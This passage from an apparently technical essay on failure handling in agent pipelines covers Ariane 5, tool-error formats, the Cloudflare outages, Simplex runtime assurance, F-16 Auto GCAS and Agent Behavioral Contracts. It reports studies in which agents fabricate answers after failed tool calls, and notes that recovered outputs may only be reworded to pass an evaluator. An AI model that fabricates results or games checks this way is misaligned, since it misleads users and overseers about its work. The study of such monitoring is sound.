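Garlington's objections make "probably" too strong. Contracts were not necessary either, since the board found that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault. But the board supports a narrower version of Jézéquel and Meyer's argument. It found that the unit's specification omitted the operating limits that its design imposed, and that stating them would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. On a web page that collects comments by Dewar and other programmers, Jézéquel replies to Garlington that contracts are neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, but that engineers must check a component's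 specification before they reuse it. The same check is needed when a team moves an agent to a new kind of document or replaces its model.

The dispute concerns the first fault. Jézéquel and Meyer write that the exception crashed the on-board computers, but by the board's account the on-board computer kept running and swung the nozzles. A precondition on the conversion would not have helped that computer distinguish an error report from flight data.

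### A result that is either a value or an error

The second fault suggests that pipeline components must report failure in a form that the consumer cannot parse as a normal result. If a component sends plain numbers and every bit pattern is a valid number, no pattern is left to mean "failed". Reserving a special value such as −1 helps only if the consumer knows the convention.

Many programming languages let a developer declare a result that has two distinct forms. In the office, the component that reads the total could return this type:

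```
type Total = Value(amount) | Error(reason)

match read_total(invoice):
    Value(amount) -> pay(vendor, amount)
    Error(reason) -> hold(invoice, reason)
```

The `pay` function accepts an amount, not a `Total`, so the program must check which form it received before it can pay anyone. In a language such as Rust, the compiler rejects a program that leaves out the error case. The type only ensures that a failure the component has detected is still a failure when it reaches the consumer. It cannot detect a wrong amount inside `Value`, so the office still needs its arithmetic check.

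The Model Context Protocol follows this rule for some failures. If a client requests an unknown tool, the reply contains an "error" object in place of the result. But if a tool runs and fails, the server returns an ordinary result marked "complete". The error message goes in the text field that would have held the answer, and a separate flag, "isError", is set to true. A client that reads the text and ignores the flag treats the error message as an answer, much as the on-board computer treated an error report as flight data.

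The explanation is meant to help the model retry, but *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (2026) points out that these results have no standard fields for the cause of the failure or for whether a retry is safe. If the office's payment tool times out after sending the money, a retry could pay the supplier twice.

### How agents handle failed tools

A compiler can force a conventional program to handle an error, but it can't make a model that reads text do the same. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested how agents respond to faulty tool results. They gave four agents tasks that involved real files, databases and a local web server, and made a chosen tool call fail. Each task had a known answer that the agent could still reach another way.

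One experiment kept the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Four models each ran 27 tasks three times, for a total of 324 runs per kind of tool result. A separate model compared the final answers with the known ones. "Fabricated" means that the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value, and "honest failure" means that it reported the data as unavailable or gave no result.

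| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| An explicit denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

The share of honest failures hardly changed. With an explicit denial, agents fabricated less and found the correct answer more often, presumably because the denial led them to look for another route. The difference between an empty result and a denial is small enough to be due to chance. The benefit also depended on the model. Fabrication fell from 25% with partial data to 0% with a denial for DeepSeek-V4, but only from 37% to 33% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

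Partial data is harder to handle because nothing marks it as a failure. In one of Kaynar and colleagues' examples, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The agent had not invented any values. Instructing agents never to invent values did not reduce fabrication on such faults (38% without the instruction, 40% with it).

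In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how the label on a failed tool result affects a model's answer. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, 688 questions that it could answer only with a tool, and made every tool result unusable. When the result was labelled "status: error", no answer was dishonest, meaning that none asserted an unsupported value or gave a false reason for refusing. When the label was "status: ok" and the value was redacted, 45.3% of answers were dishonest.

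The label probably does not account for the whole difference. Results marked "ok" that contained no data led to dishonest answers only 8.1% of the time, and visibly truncated ones 3.5%. As in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, the most dangerous results had other content where the answer should have been.

Sethi and colleagues then required the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before each answer, which reduced dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9% overall. The line works somewhat like the two-form type, because a program can read it and withhold the answer. When models omitted the line, they fabricated nearly half their answers, so the program should treat a missing line as a failure. The benchmark contained no usable results, so it does not measure how often the model would write "FAILED" above a good answer.

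The position of an error message also affects what a model does next. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) found that when a temporary failure was reported only in the tool's message, five of six open models retried the call in at most 37% of cases. Repeating the error in a new user turn, with a sentence of advice such as "retrying the same call is expected to succeed", raised success after explicit errors on the ToolMaze benchmark by 14.2 percentage points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones. It brought no measurable gain on a second benchmark that mixes visible failures with silently corrupted data. Repeating the error this way also carries a security risk, because it copies text from the tool into a turn that the model may treat as coming from its user.

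Silent failures also occur in tools that nobody has sabotaged. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, confirmed 91 cases across 15 scientific databases and similar resources in which a call appeared to succeed but information or functions were missing or wrong. They chose resources with suspected faults, so the count is not an estimate of how common such failures are. In 77 cases, the problem arose in the resource's interface or in the wrapper code that connects the resource to the agent.

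A wrapper is therefore a good place to turn silent failures into explicit ones. If a database reports 10,000 matching records but returns only 1,000, the wrapper can compare the two counts and return an error or a result marked as partial. Similarly, if an invoice table has three rows and the office's parser can read only the first two, the parser should return `Error("read 2 of 3 rows")` rather than a sum of 650 euros.

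## Cloudflare, November 2025: one invalid file and two responses

On 18 November 2025, a program at Cloudflare detected an invalid file and produced an explicit error. The code that received the error had no way to continue without the file, so the program crashed. Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up pages and filtering out attacks. The company estimates that about 20% of websites use it (Krebs on Security, 2025). Many of those sites showed visitors an error page intermittently for about three hours.

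### From a database query to a blocked visitor

*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, by the company's chief executive (Prince, 2025), traces the failure to the pipeline that detects bots (automated visitors). Every five minutes, a database query listed the features, or traits of a request, that a machine-learning model uses to tell bots from people. The pipeline wrote the list to a "feature file" and sent it to every machine in the network. On each machine, a proxy, the program that passes traffic between visitors and websites, loaded the file so that the model could score each request. A score of 1 means the visitor is almost certainly a bot, and 99 means it is almost certainly a person (Cloudflare, *Bot scores*). Cloudflare's customers, the website operators, write rules that act on these scores.

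The query looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying a database. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database permissions so that the query could also access a second database, which held the underlying copies of the table. The query then returned duplicate columns, which went into the file. The proxies reserved memory for at most 200 features. The model used about 60, but the bad file had more than 200.

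The limit protected memory but was a poor test for duplicates. A file that listed all 60 features twice would have had 120 rows and passed. Meyer (2025), in *CloudFlare outage*, asks "Where were the contracts?" The question is fair for the query, because a postcondition that each feature name appears only once would have caught the fault before the file went out. But the proxy already had a working precondition on the number of features, and the file failed it. As with the overflow on Ariane 5, the software detected the problem and then responded badly.

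### An error page and a score of zero

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy, FL, to a new one, FL2, and both received the bad file.

Cloudflare wrote FL2 in Rust. The code that checked the file returned either a value or an error, like the office's `Total` type. But Rust also allows a call to `unwrap`, which extracts the value or crashes the program if there is none. FL2 called `unwrap` on the error, so visitors whose requests needed a bot score received a server error. The type passed the error to the consumer but could not supply a sensible response to it.

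FL kept running and gave every request a score of 0. Cloudflare's documentation defines 0 as "not computed" and warns that it does not mark a request as safe or human. A copy of Cloudflare's *Bot signals* from April 2025 gives the same meaning, so the convention predates the incident. But rules that block low scores also match 0, so customers with such rules blocked people. For example, a rule in Cloudflare's *Custom rules* blocks visitors to a login page if their score is below 30, unless they are verified bots such as search engines.

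| Customer's setting | Scores it acts on | Effect when every score is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Custom rule like the example | Below 30 | Blocks people as well as bots |
| Built-in setting for definite bots | 1 | Lets definite bots through |
| Built-in setting for likely bots | 2 to 29 | Lets likely bots through |
| No rule that uses the score | None | None |

The effects on the built-in settings are inferred from the documented ranges. Prince reports only that there were false blocks and that some customers noticed nothing.

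If that inference is right, the same zero made the system fail closed for some customers and open for others, though none of them had chosen either outcome. FL2's crash didn't reflect a decision about risk either, because a bank's login page and a public recipe could return the same error. The response each customer got depended on whether Cloudflare had migrated them to FL2.

The zero was also harder to notice than the crash. An error page shows up in any monitoring system, but a customer's log would record each blocked person as a stopped bot. Many of the agents in Weng and colleagues' audit have the same weakness, because they replace an invalid reply with a default. A safer interface would leave the score empty and report its status in a separate field, so that anyone writing a rule has to decide what to do when the score is missing. Customers can approximate this by blocking scores from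 1 to 29 and writing a separate rule for 0. The rule for 0 should not block every request it matches, because some ordinary requests also get a 0, such as those that another feature redirects before the bot check runs.

### Why the diagnosis took two hours

Engineers began investigating at 11:32 but did not concentrate on the feature file until 13:37. The permissions change was reaching the database cluster gradually, so the query, which ran every five minutes, produced a bad file when it ran on an updated part of the cluster and a good one when it ran on an old part. Each new file replaced the last across the whole network. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) describes how the same website test could succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45.

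The engineers suspected an attack because internal faults seldom repair themselves. Their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's infrastructure, happened to fail at the same time. The team also spent time trying to fix a storage service that depends on the proxy, because the first symptoms appeared there. At 14:24 they stopped producing new feature files, and by 14:30 they had installed an old one by hand across the network.

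Proxies that failed stale would have done the same thing automatically by rejecting each bad file and keeping the last good one. Suppose a share p of the cluster has the new permissions and each query runs on a random part of it. The chance that n files in a row are bad is pⁿ. Halfway through the change, the chance of an hour without a good file (twelve files) is 0.5¹², or 1 in 4,096. When 90% of the cluster has the new permissions, the chance is 28%. For most of the rollout, the proxies would have had a file less than an hour old, and visitors would have noticed nothing.

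The engineers might not have noticed anything either. Once the change reached the whole cluster, every new file would have been bad, and the machines would have kept using the old one indefinitely. Entropic Thoughts' *Questions for Cloudflare* criticizes Cloudflare's account and proposed fixes for mentioning many control paths but very few feedback paths. A system that falls back to an old file needs at least one feedback path, so that each machine reports the age of its file and raises an alarm when it rejects a new one.

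### From "fail open" to the last valid file

Prince promised that Cloudflare would check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks input from users. Under the Eiffel tutorial's distinction, these internal files would then fall under ordinary error handling rather than contracts.

A second outage followed on 5 December, before Cloudflare had finished its improvements. Engineers disabled an internal testing tool with a kill switch, which quickly turns off a misbehaving rule, but they had never used it on that type of rule. The old proxy skipped the rule as intended, then looked for the results the rule would have produced and hit an error. The outage affected about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for 25 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025). This time FL2 kept working, so neither proxy was consistently safer.

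In the same post, Cloudflare promised "Fail-Open" error handling. If a configuration file was corrupt or out of range, the system would log the error and either return to a known good state or pass traffic without a score. These two policies have different consequences for security. Returning to a known good state (failing stale) still produces a score that can stop a bot.

Two weeks later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a recovery plan that took priority over all other work. It identified two places where the software should have contained the November failure. The code that read the file should have fallen back on validated defaults, and if the bot module failed anyway, the proxy should have let traffic through with "a passable classification".

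Depending on how Cloudflare implements it, a passable classification could misclassify traffic as the zero did, but in the opposite direction. If the proxy gave every unscored request a 50, customers would stop blocking people, but their rules would treat every bot as a likely human, and customers could not tell from the data that the check had not run. Passing traffic with no score avoids this, as long as customers' rules can detect that the score is missing.

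Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), published on 1 May, announced that the work was complete and set the order of the responses. A system now uses its last known good configuration where possible. If it has none, it fails open or closed, depending on whether Cloudflare judged reduced service better than no service in that case; Bot Management fails open.

### Staged rollout and automatic reversal

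Cloudflare already released new software in stages, starting with its employees and then its free customers, and automatically reversed a release if something went wrong. Configuration changes skipped these stages and reached the whole network within seconds. A new system, Snapstone, now releases configuration gradually too, monitors the network's health, and restores the previous version if it worsens. According to Cloudflare, the November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected the failure.

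This is plausible for FL2, because a crash produces error codes that are easy to count. FL's zeros produced no errors, so a staged rollout would catch them only if it also tracked the distribution of scores. Agent pipelines need that kind of tracking, because a new prompt or model is more likely to change the answers than to crash the program. The office could try a new model on 2% of its invoices and go back to the old one if a larger share of them fails the arithmetic check.

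A staged rollout also takes time, which matters for bot detection because attackers change their tactics quickly. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant changes are often useful but rarely necessary.

The Code Orange work itself caused an outage on 20 February 2026. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new cleanup task that was meant to request only the blocks of internet addresses awaiting deletion. The task sent the filter's name without a value, so the server ignored the filter and returned every block that customers had brought to Cloudflare. The task then started deleting them, and had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks when an engineer stopped it. The damage was limited because the task worked through the blocks gradually. A contract on the request could have rejected the empty filter, and a limit on the number of deletions could have stopped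 the task whatever the bug was.

### When an old file is safe

Failing stale works when the data changes slowly and the system enforces a maximum age. Most traits that gave a bot away at 11:20 would still have done so at 14:30, and Cloudflare estimated that the worst loss would have been some real-time fine-tuning of the model. After a month, bot operators might have adapted. If the hourly harm from using old data grows with its age, the system should stop using the data once that harm exceeds the hourly harm of the next-best response. Nobody can measure this harm exactly, but a rough age limit is better than none. The May post does not give one for the feature file.

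Access, Cloudflare's login service for companies' internal applications, used old verdicts sensibly during the November outage. People who had already logged in kept their sessions, while new logins failed and nobody got in without authentication. A session is an old "pass" verdict that a company can set to expire.

Using an old file is dangerous when it lacks an important recent change. If the office's vendor server stops responding, last night's copy of the approved list would let most payments continue. But if the office removed a vendor for fraud this morning, the check would fail open for that vendor and allow the payments it most needs to block. The office could use the old list for small payments and hold the large ones. Falling back to the old file also lets an attacker who can make every new file invalid keep a defence permanently out of date.

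Failing stale has a drawback even when the old data is accurate. Tuber and Trumic plan to serve customers' address settings from saved snapshots, which would keep traffic flowing while engineers repair a damaged database. Customers couldn't directly update those settings until the repair was finished.

### A customer who relies on the score for security

Cloudflare calls failing open "a much better outcome than downtime". That is probably true for a newspaper, but an online shop under attack from bots that try stolen passwords might lose more in an hour of unfiltered traffic than in an hour offline. In December Cloudflare said that some services would probably let customers choose between failing open and closed, but the May post describes only choices Cloudflare made itself.

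Failing closed did not reliably protect such customers in November, however, because some of them bypassed Cloudflare. At about 11:48, ThousandEyes saw the first websites redirect visitors straight to their own servers, which made the sites reachable again but without any of Cloudflare's protection. Aaron Turner of IANS Research told Krebs on Security that several prominent sites did this over about eight hours, and that attackers could have spotted the change in public address records. One company saw a huge increase in its logs and had not yet worked out how much of it was malicious. Some customers therefore gave up their whole firewall because of a missing bot score, when they could have kept it if the bot check had failed open.

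Other customers could not log in to switch off the rules that were blocking everyone, because the login page for Cloudflare's control panel depended on Turnstile, the company's test for human visitors, which was also down. Only customers who already had an open session or an access token for automated programs could still make changes.

A shop that relies on the score can reduce its exposure by choosing how each page responds when the score is missing. Visitors without a score could still browse the products, but anyone trying to reach an account would have to enter a one-time code that the shop's own servers check. A bot with a stolen password would then also need the code, even if the shop had to bypass Cloudflare altogether.

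## Aircraft runtime assurance: switching to a simpler backup controller

Runtime assurance gives an aircraft a backup controller that computes new steering commands, and engineers need to know in advance that those commands will be safe. The aircraft can't fall back on an old command, as Cloudflare's proxies could have fallen back on an old feature file, because its position changes within a second, while bots change slowly.

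### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha developed Simplex, the best-known runtime assurance design, in the 1990s. A capable controller that nobody has proved safe normally runs the system, while a simpler, verified controller stands by. A decision module, also verified, switches to the simpler controller when the capable one is about to cause harm.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers can prove a slow sorting program correct but not a fast one. The fast program runs first, inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange the list but not add, change or delete items. The wrapper then checks that the items are in order, which takes a single pass. If they are not, or if a timer runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct whatever errors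 the fast program makes.

Steering commands are harder to check because there may be no way to tell whether a given rudder movement is correct. But a program can calculate where the movement would take the aircraft. Simplex rejects any command that might take the system outside the region where the simple controller can still stabilise it, and accepts all others. The contract therefore applies to the state an output leads to rather than to the output itself.

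Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated new software, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. Unlike Ariane 5's identical units, the two controllers are unlikely to share a design error. But Foo explains in slides on Sha's 2001 paper (both titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*) that reliability depends less on how much the components differ than on having one that is simple and reliable.

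### When to switch

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes states that break no rule from states that are safe. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but no driver could stop it in time. The decision module must switch while the backup can still keep the system safe, usually well before anything has gone wrong.

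Suppose a drone flies at a wall at 10 m/s and its backup controller can brake at 5 m/s². Braking takes 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres. Checking the drone's position and starting the brakes takes 0.3 seconds, during which the drone covers another 3 metres. With d for the distance to the wall, v for the speed, a for the braking rate and t for the delay, the drone can stop only if

d ≥ v²/(2a) + vt,

so the switch must come by 13 metres. If it comes at 12 metres, the drone has 9 metres left for braking and hits the wall at about 3 m/s.

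This calculation assumes the drone holds its speed during the delay. But the unproven main controller is still in charge for those 0.3 seconds and may be accelerating the drone. If it can accelerate the drone at 5 m/s², the drone could reach 11.5 m/s before it starts to brake and need about 16.5 metres in total to stop. A designer who doesn't trust the main controller should use the larger figure.

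The backup has to end in a state where the system can remain safely. Braking is a good backup for a drone because the drone can hover afterwards. Hobbs and colleagues also describe a fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop but can circle, and a spacecraft, which can enter a safe orbit. For the office, quarantine is such a state until the invoice falls due.

The designer must also decide when the main controller regains control. If it does so as soon as the danger has passed, the two controllers may alternate rapidly near the limit, which can wear out the motors. A "latched" design avoids this by keeping the backup in control until a separate condition is met.

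Some systems correct a command instead of switching controllers. They calculate the safe command closest to the one requested, so the drone slows smoothly as it approaches the wall. This form of repair is safer than changing the invoice total from 810 to 740, because the program can calculate which corrections are safe.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance in the F-16

Since 2014, US Air Force F-16 fighters have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Here the pilot is the capable but unproven controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the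 ground.

The system uses navigation data, the aircraft's known performance and a stored terrain map, according to the *Auto GCAS* page from Lockheed Martin, which helped develop it. It projects the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. If that path would come within a safety buffer of the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It does not intervene in a steep dive from high altitude as long as a later recovery would still work. The F-16 version always uses this one manoeuvre, which engineers could verify beforehand and pilots already knew from training.

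Preventing collisions ranks third among the system's top-level requirements, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". The system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order of priorities was critical to the system's acceptance.

Auto GCAS must also not start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed. It therefore fails open, leaving the pilot in control when it has no reliable verdict. An introduction to the system by the FAA VAIL Project explains that it does nothing if it can't confirm that it is making things safer. Failing open makes sense here because pilots rarely fly into the ground, while a recovery based on faulty navigation data could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the terrain. The argument is weaker when the primary component often makes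 mistakes, as with a model that misreads one invoice in five.

The developers also worked to prevent nuisance activations, which block a pilot's commands unnecessarily. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, engineers decided that an activation is not a nuisance if it comes no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery would still clear the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

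During development of the automatic ground collision avoidance system, one pilot predicted that a single false activation would make pilots turn it off. False activations can therefore lead to crashes that the system would have prevented. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. If pilots turned it off on a quarter of flights, and those flights were no riskier than the rest, it would prevent about 74%.

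There is good evidence that the system works. Air Combat Command reports that a test programme completed in 2010 included 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those tests were representative, the failure rate is probably below 0.2% per activation. The Air Force Research Laboratory, in an undated count, says the system has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin puts the count at 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. In December 2026 the head of its Israeli division said the system had saved at least that many, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Israel is about to install the system on its F-16s.

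### ASTM F3269 and learned controllers

ASTM International, a standards organisation, published F3269, a standard for runtime assurance, in 2017. It first covered drones, and a 2021 revision extended it to other aircraft. The standard describes how developers can surround a complex function with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions, so that the aircraft stays safe even if the complex function behaves incorrectly.

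Runtime assurance suits neural networks, which are usually too complex for engineers to prove safe. Because the proof covers only the monitor and the backup, developers can retrain the network without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers should still have some confidence in the main controller. Researchers also use runtime assurance during training, when a "shield" blocks the network's dangerous actions.

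*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture* (Mehmood et al., 2022) removes the need to verify the backup controller in advance. Before the system carries out a command, the backup proposes a sequence of follow-up commands meant to bring the system to safety, and a checker tests that plan. If the plan passes, the system carries out the command and stores the plan; otherwise, it follows the last plan that passed. Because only the checker has to be trustworthy, the backup can be a neural network too.

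Every version still needs accurate information about the system's state. If the drone's camera doesn't detect the wall, the monitor has no distance to compare with 13 metres.

### Air France 447: people as the backup

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The measured airspeeds became inconsistent, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. One pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

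On Air France Flight 447, the automation correctly disconnected when the airspeed readings became unreliable, and the pilots took over an aircraft that was still flying normally. They could have kept it in the air by roughly maintaining its pitch and thrust. But France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, found in its 2012 final report that they had no training in handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude, or in flying the aircraft manually there. A backup controller, whether software or a person, must be able to control the aircraft from the state in which it takes over.

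The stall warning made the situation harder to understand. When the measured airspeed fell very low, the computers treated the readings used for the warning as invalid and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The system had no separate signal for invalid readings, so silence could mean either that the aircraft was not stalled or that the computers couldn't tell.

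People also need time to work out what is happening. If the drone's backup were a person who needed five seconds to understand the situation and start braking, the drone would travel 50 metres before it began to slow, so the handover would have to come 60 metres from the wall instead of 13.

A pipeline that falls back on a person should therefore hand over early and report which check failed, what the agent has already done and which information is unreliable. It should also offer a simple action that is safe to take while the person investigates. If the office's agent stops halfway through moving the vendor list to a new database, the clerk who takes over needs to know which copy the payment tool is using. The clerk should practise this handover in advance, because a clerk who only watches the agent work will gradually forget how to do the job.

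### What carries over to AI agents

Simplex does not transfer directly to free text. No simple, verified program can write a good legal summary when a model fails to, and no formula measures how close a paragraph is to a harmful mistake. A second model can judge the text, but its judgment is unproven. Some agent tasks, however, do have something close to a verified backup.

Switching to read-only mode is like braking. The program removes the agent's ability to change anything, but the agent can still look up information and explain the problem. This is safe only if reading has no side effects. For example, an agent that can open any web address could send private data to an attacker by putting the data in the address.

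If a customer service agent's draft reply fails its check, the program can send a fixed template instead, such as a message that a member of staff will answer by tomorrow. Someone can approve that wording in advance, but it is false unless a member of staff does answer by then. A substitute can also break the next component's contract and cause a second failure, for example if that component requires an order number and the template has none. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) addresses this problem in control systems by combining Simplex with contracts between the components.

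The pipeline's closest equivalent to the switching condition is whether it can still undo what the agent has done, because it is safe as long as it can. Suppose the office's bank sends queued payments at 17:00, checking a payment takes up to ten minutes, and cancelling one takes five. The check must start by 16:45, because after 17:00 the office can only ask the supplier to return the money. The program should therefore distinguish irreversible actions from reversible ones, and finish every check before an irreversible action starts. As in black-box Simplex, it can also confirm before each step that it has a working way to undo the agent's actions.

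### A runtime layer for robot agents

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) applies runtime assurance to robots controlled by AI agents. The agent proposes an action, such as grasping an object, and a separate layer allows, modifies or denies it, or refers it to a person. The layer then monitors the action and can pause it, stop it or return the robot to an earlier safe state. If the layer crashes, all actions halt by default.

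In simulation, Qin and colleagues' layer stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they began, the same share as two designs that check only beforehand. Those designs can't detect a problem that arises later, such as a person walking into the robot's workspace. The layer detected 61.3% of violations during an action.

The miss rate mostly reflects the detection probabilities that the researchers chose for the simulation. They set the monitor's probability to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the environment, for an average of 0.6. The result shows that the software behaved roughly as programmed, but it doesn't measure how often real sensors would miss a violation. When they set the probability to 1 everywhere, detection rose to 96.4% and no unsafe action continued. They warn that higher sensitivity causes more false alarms but don't report a false-alarm rate during execution, so the results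 can't show which setting is best.

Failing closed doesn't help with these misses, because the layer detects no problem and the robot continues. The layer detected people near the robot only 24.8% of the time, mainly because it ignored signals that someone was nearby except in the environment designed for sharing space with people. If someone approached a robot unexpectedly, it would be configured for the wrong environment.

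Returning to an earlier safe state worked only 53.3% of the time, partly because some actions in the simulation could not be undone. Developers who rely on undo should measure how often it works and require approval before any action that cannot be undone.

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that halting everything could cause failures when timing matters. Stopping a robot arm in mid-air may be harmless, but if the arm is pressing someone against a table, it needs a backup controller that moves it away.

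## Agent Behavioral Contracts: repairing and retrying a failed output

Most of what a language model writes has no verified backup like an aircraft's second controller, so when an output fails its check, a pipeline usually asks the model to correct it or try again. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) makes this correction part of the contract and gives it a deadline.

### Hard rules, soft rules and a deadline

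Bhardwaj's contract has four parts. Preconditions and invariants work much as they do in Eiffel, with the invariants checked at every step. Governance rules limit the agent's actions, for example with a spending cap or a list of forbidden tools. Recovery steps specify what the software does after a violation.

Invariants and governance rules can be hard or soft. A single violation of a hard rule breaches the contract. An agent may break a soft rule if it complies again within k steps. If the contract has no recovery step for a soft violation, the software reports the failure and leaves it to a person or a supervising program.

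Because a model's answers vary, the contract asks for a probability rather than perfection. An agent satisfies it if each of these statements is true of a session with probability at least p:

- The agent never breaks a hard rule.
- Whenever the share of soft rules it satisfies falls below 1 − δ, that share returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

For example, with p = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, in at least 99% of sessions soft compliance must return to 90% or higher within three steps whenever it drops below that level. The office could make a polite tone in emails to suppliers a soft rule, because a later message can make up for a rude one. "Pay only approved vendors" has to be a hard rule, because returning to compliance two steps later does not recover the money.

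Bhardwaj illustrates the value of recovery with an agent that complies at each step with probability 0.99. Over 100 independent steps, it has a 36.6% chance of never breaking a rule. If recovery repairs 95% of violations in time, the chance that every violation is repaired is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95%. However, repairing every violation is a weaker requirement than never breaking a rule, and the agent breaks a rule about once per session with or without recovery.

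### The drift bound

The contract also comes with a mathematical bound on "drift", a score from 0 to 1. The score combines the share of rules an agent is breaking with the difference between its recent mix of actions and a reference mix from well-behaved sessions. Bhardwaj models drift D over time t as

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW.

Here α is the rate at which the agent drifts when nothing corrects it, γ is the strength of recovery, and σ dW is random noise. Recovery offsets new drift when α = γD, so in the long run drift averages α/γ. If α is 0.02 per step and γ is 0.2, the average is 0.1.

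This result follows from the equation, so its usefulness depends on whether agents behave as the equation assumes. Both rates must stay constant, the pull must grow in proportion to the drift, the noise must keep the same strength, and the session must last long enough for drift to settle. The main condition, γ > α, is also weak because it guarantees only that the average score is below 1, and the score cannot exceed 1 anyway.

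Bhardwaj's measurements fit the model only loosely. Under the model, average drift that starts low should rise quickly and then level off. In twelve-turn sessions with GPT-5.2, it stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then climbed to 0.169. Switching recovery off should also have weakened γ and raised drift, but in a separate test of four language models, each one's average drift was the same to three decimal places with or without it. The software is described as scoring replies before it corrects them, which could hide a correction's effect within one turn but should not hide a lasting effect on later turns.

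### What 1,980 sessions measured

Bhardwaj ran 1,980 live sessions in which seven models from six vendors gave financial advice. The contract had twelve rules that the software could evaluate. GPT-4o-mini, one of the seven models, also judged whether each reply followed the rules, including its own replies. Agents under contract saw the rules in their prompt, and when a reply broke a soft rule, the software named the rule and asked once for a new reply. The other agents saw no rules and received no corrections. In a separate benchmark of 200 scenarios, the software found every labelled violation in prewritten records, but this shows only that it applies its own rules correctly.

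In the main comparison, the software recorded 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session with a contract and 0 to 0.3 without one. Bhardwaj calls this a "transparency effect" because the contract reveals violations that would otherwise go unseen. But a system without a detector will record zero violations however badly its agent behaves. On that reading, the comparison shows that the contract detects violations, but not that it improves outcomes.

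Bhardwaj also writes that the sessions without a contract went through the same evaluator afterwards. If the low figures come from that replay, the result is worse for the contract, because agents given the soft rules broke about six per session, compared with almost none for agents without them.

The hard rules allow a fairer comparison, since the evaluator applied them to both groups. Average compliance was 97.3% with a contract and 96.1% without. Mistral Large 3 gained the most, rising from 83.8% to 88.2%. The software logged hard violations but did not correct them, so the gain probably came from putting the rules in the prompt.

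In the twelve-turn sessions, recovery rates for soft violations ranged from 100% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 to 50% for Llama 3.3 70B and 17% for Mistral Large 3. A violation counted as recovered once the output passed the evaluator again, so these rates may include answers that were reworded to pass rather than improved. In the test with recovery switched off, soft compliance did not change. An overall reliability score fell by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but recovery is one of the terms in that score.

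The contract text in the prompt also accidentally triggered the cloud provider's own content filter, because it contained phrases such as "session termination". The filter blocked 40–60% of legitimate sessions until Bhardwaj chose a less strict setting and softened the wording. A team that adds a contract to a pipeline with existing filters should test the two together.

By default, the library only reports soft violations, and developers have to write the recovery steps themselves.

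### Combining contracts along a chain

Suppose one agent in the office reads an invoice and a second prepares the payment. Bhardwaj gives four conditions under which their separate contracts add up to a contract for the pair:

1. The first agent's output has a type that the second accepts.
2. The first agent's postcondition, together with any check at the handoff, implies the second agent's precondition.
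3. The first agent's rules permit no action that the second agent's rules forbid.
4. After the first agent recovers from a violation, its output still meets the second agent's precondition.

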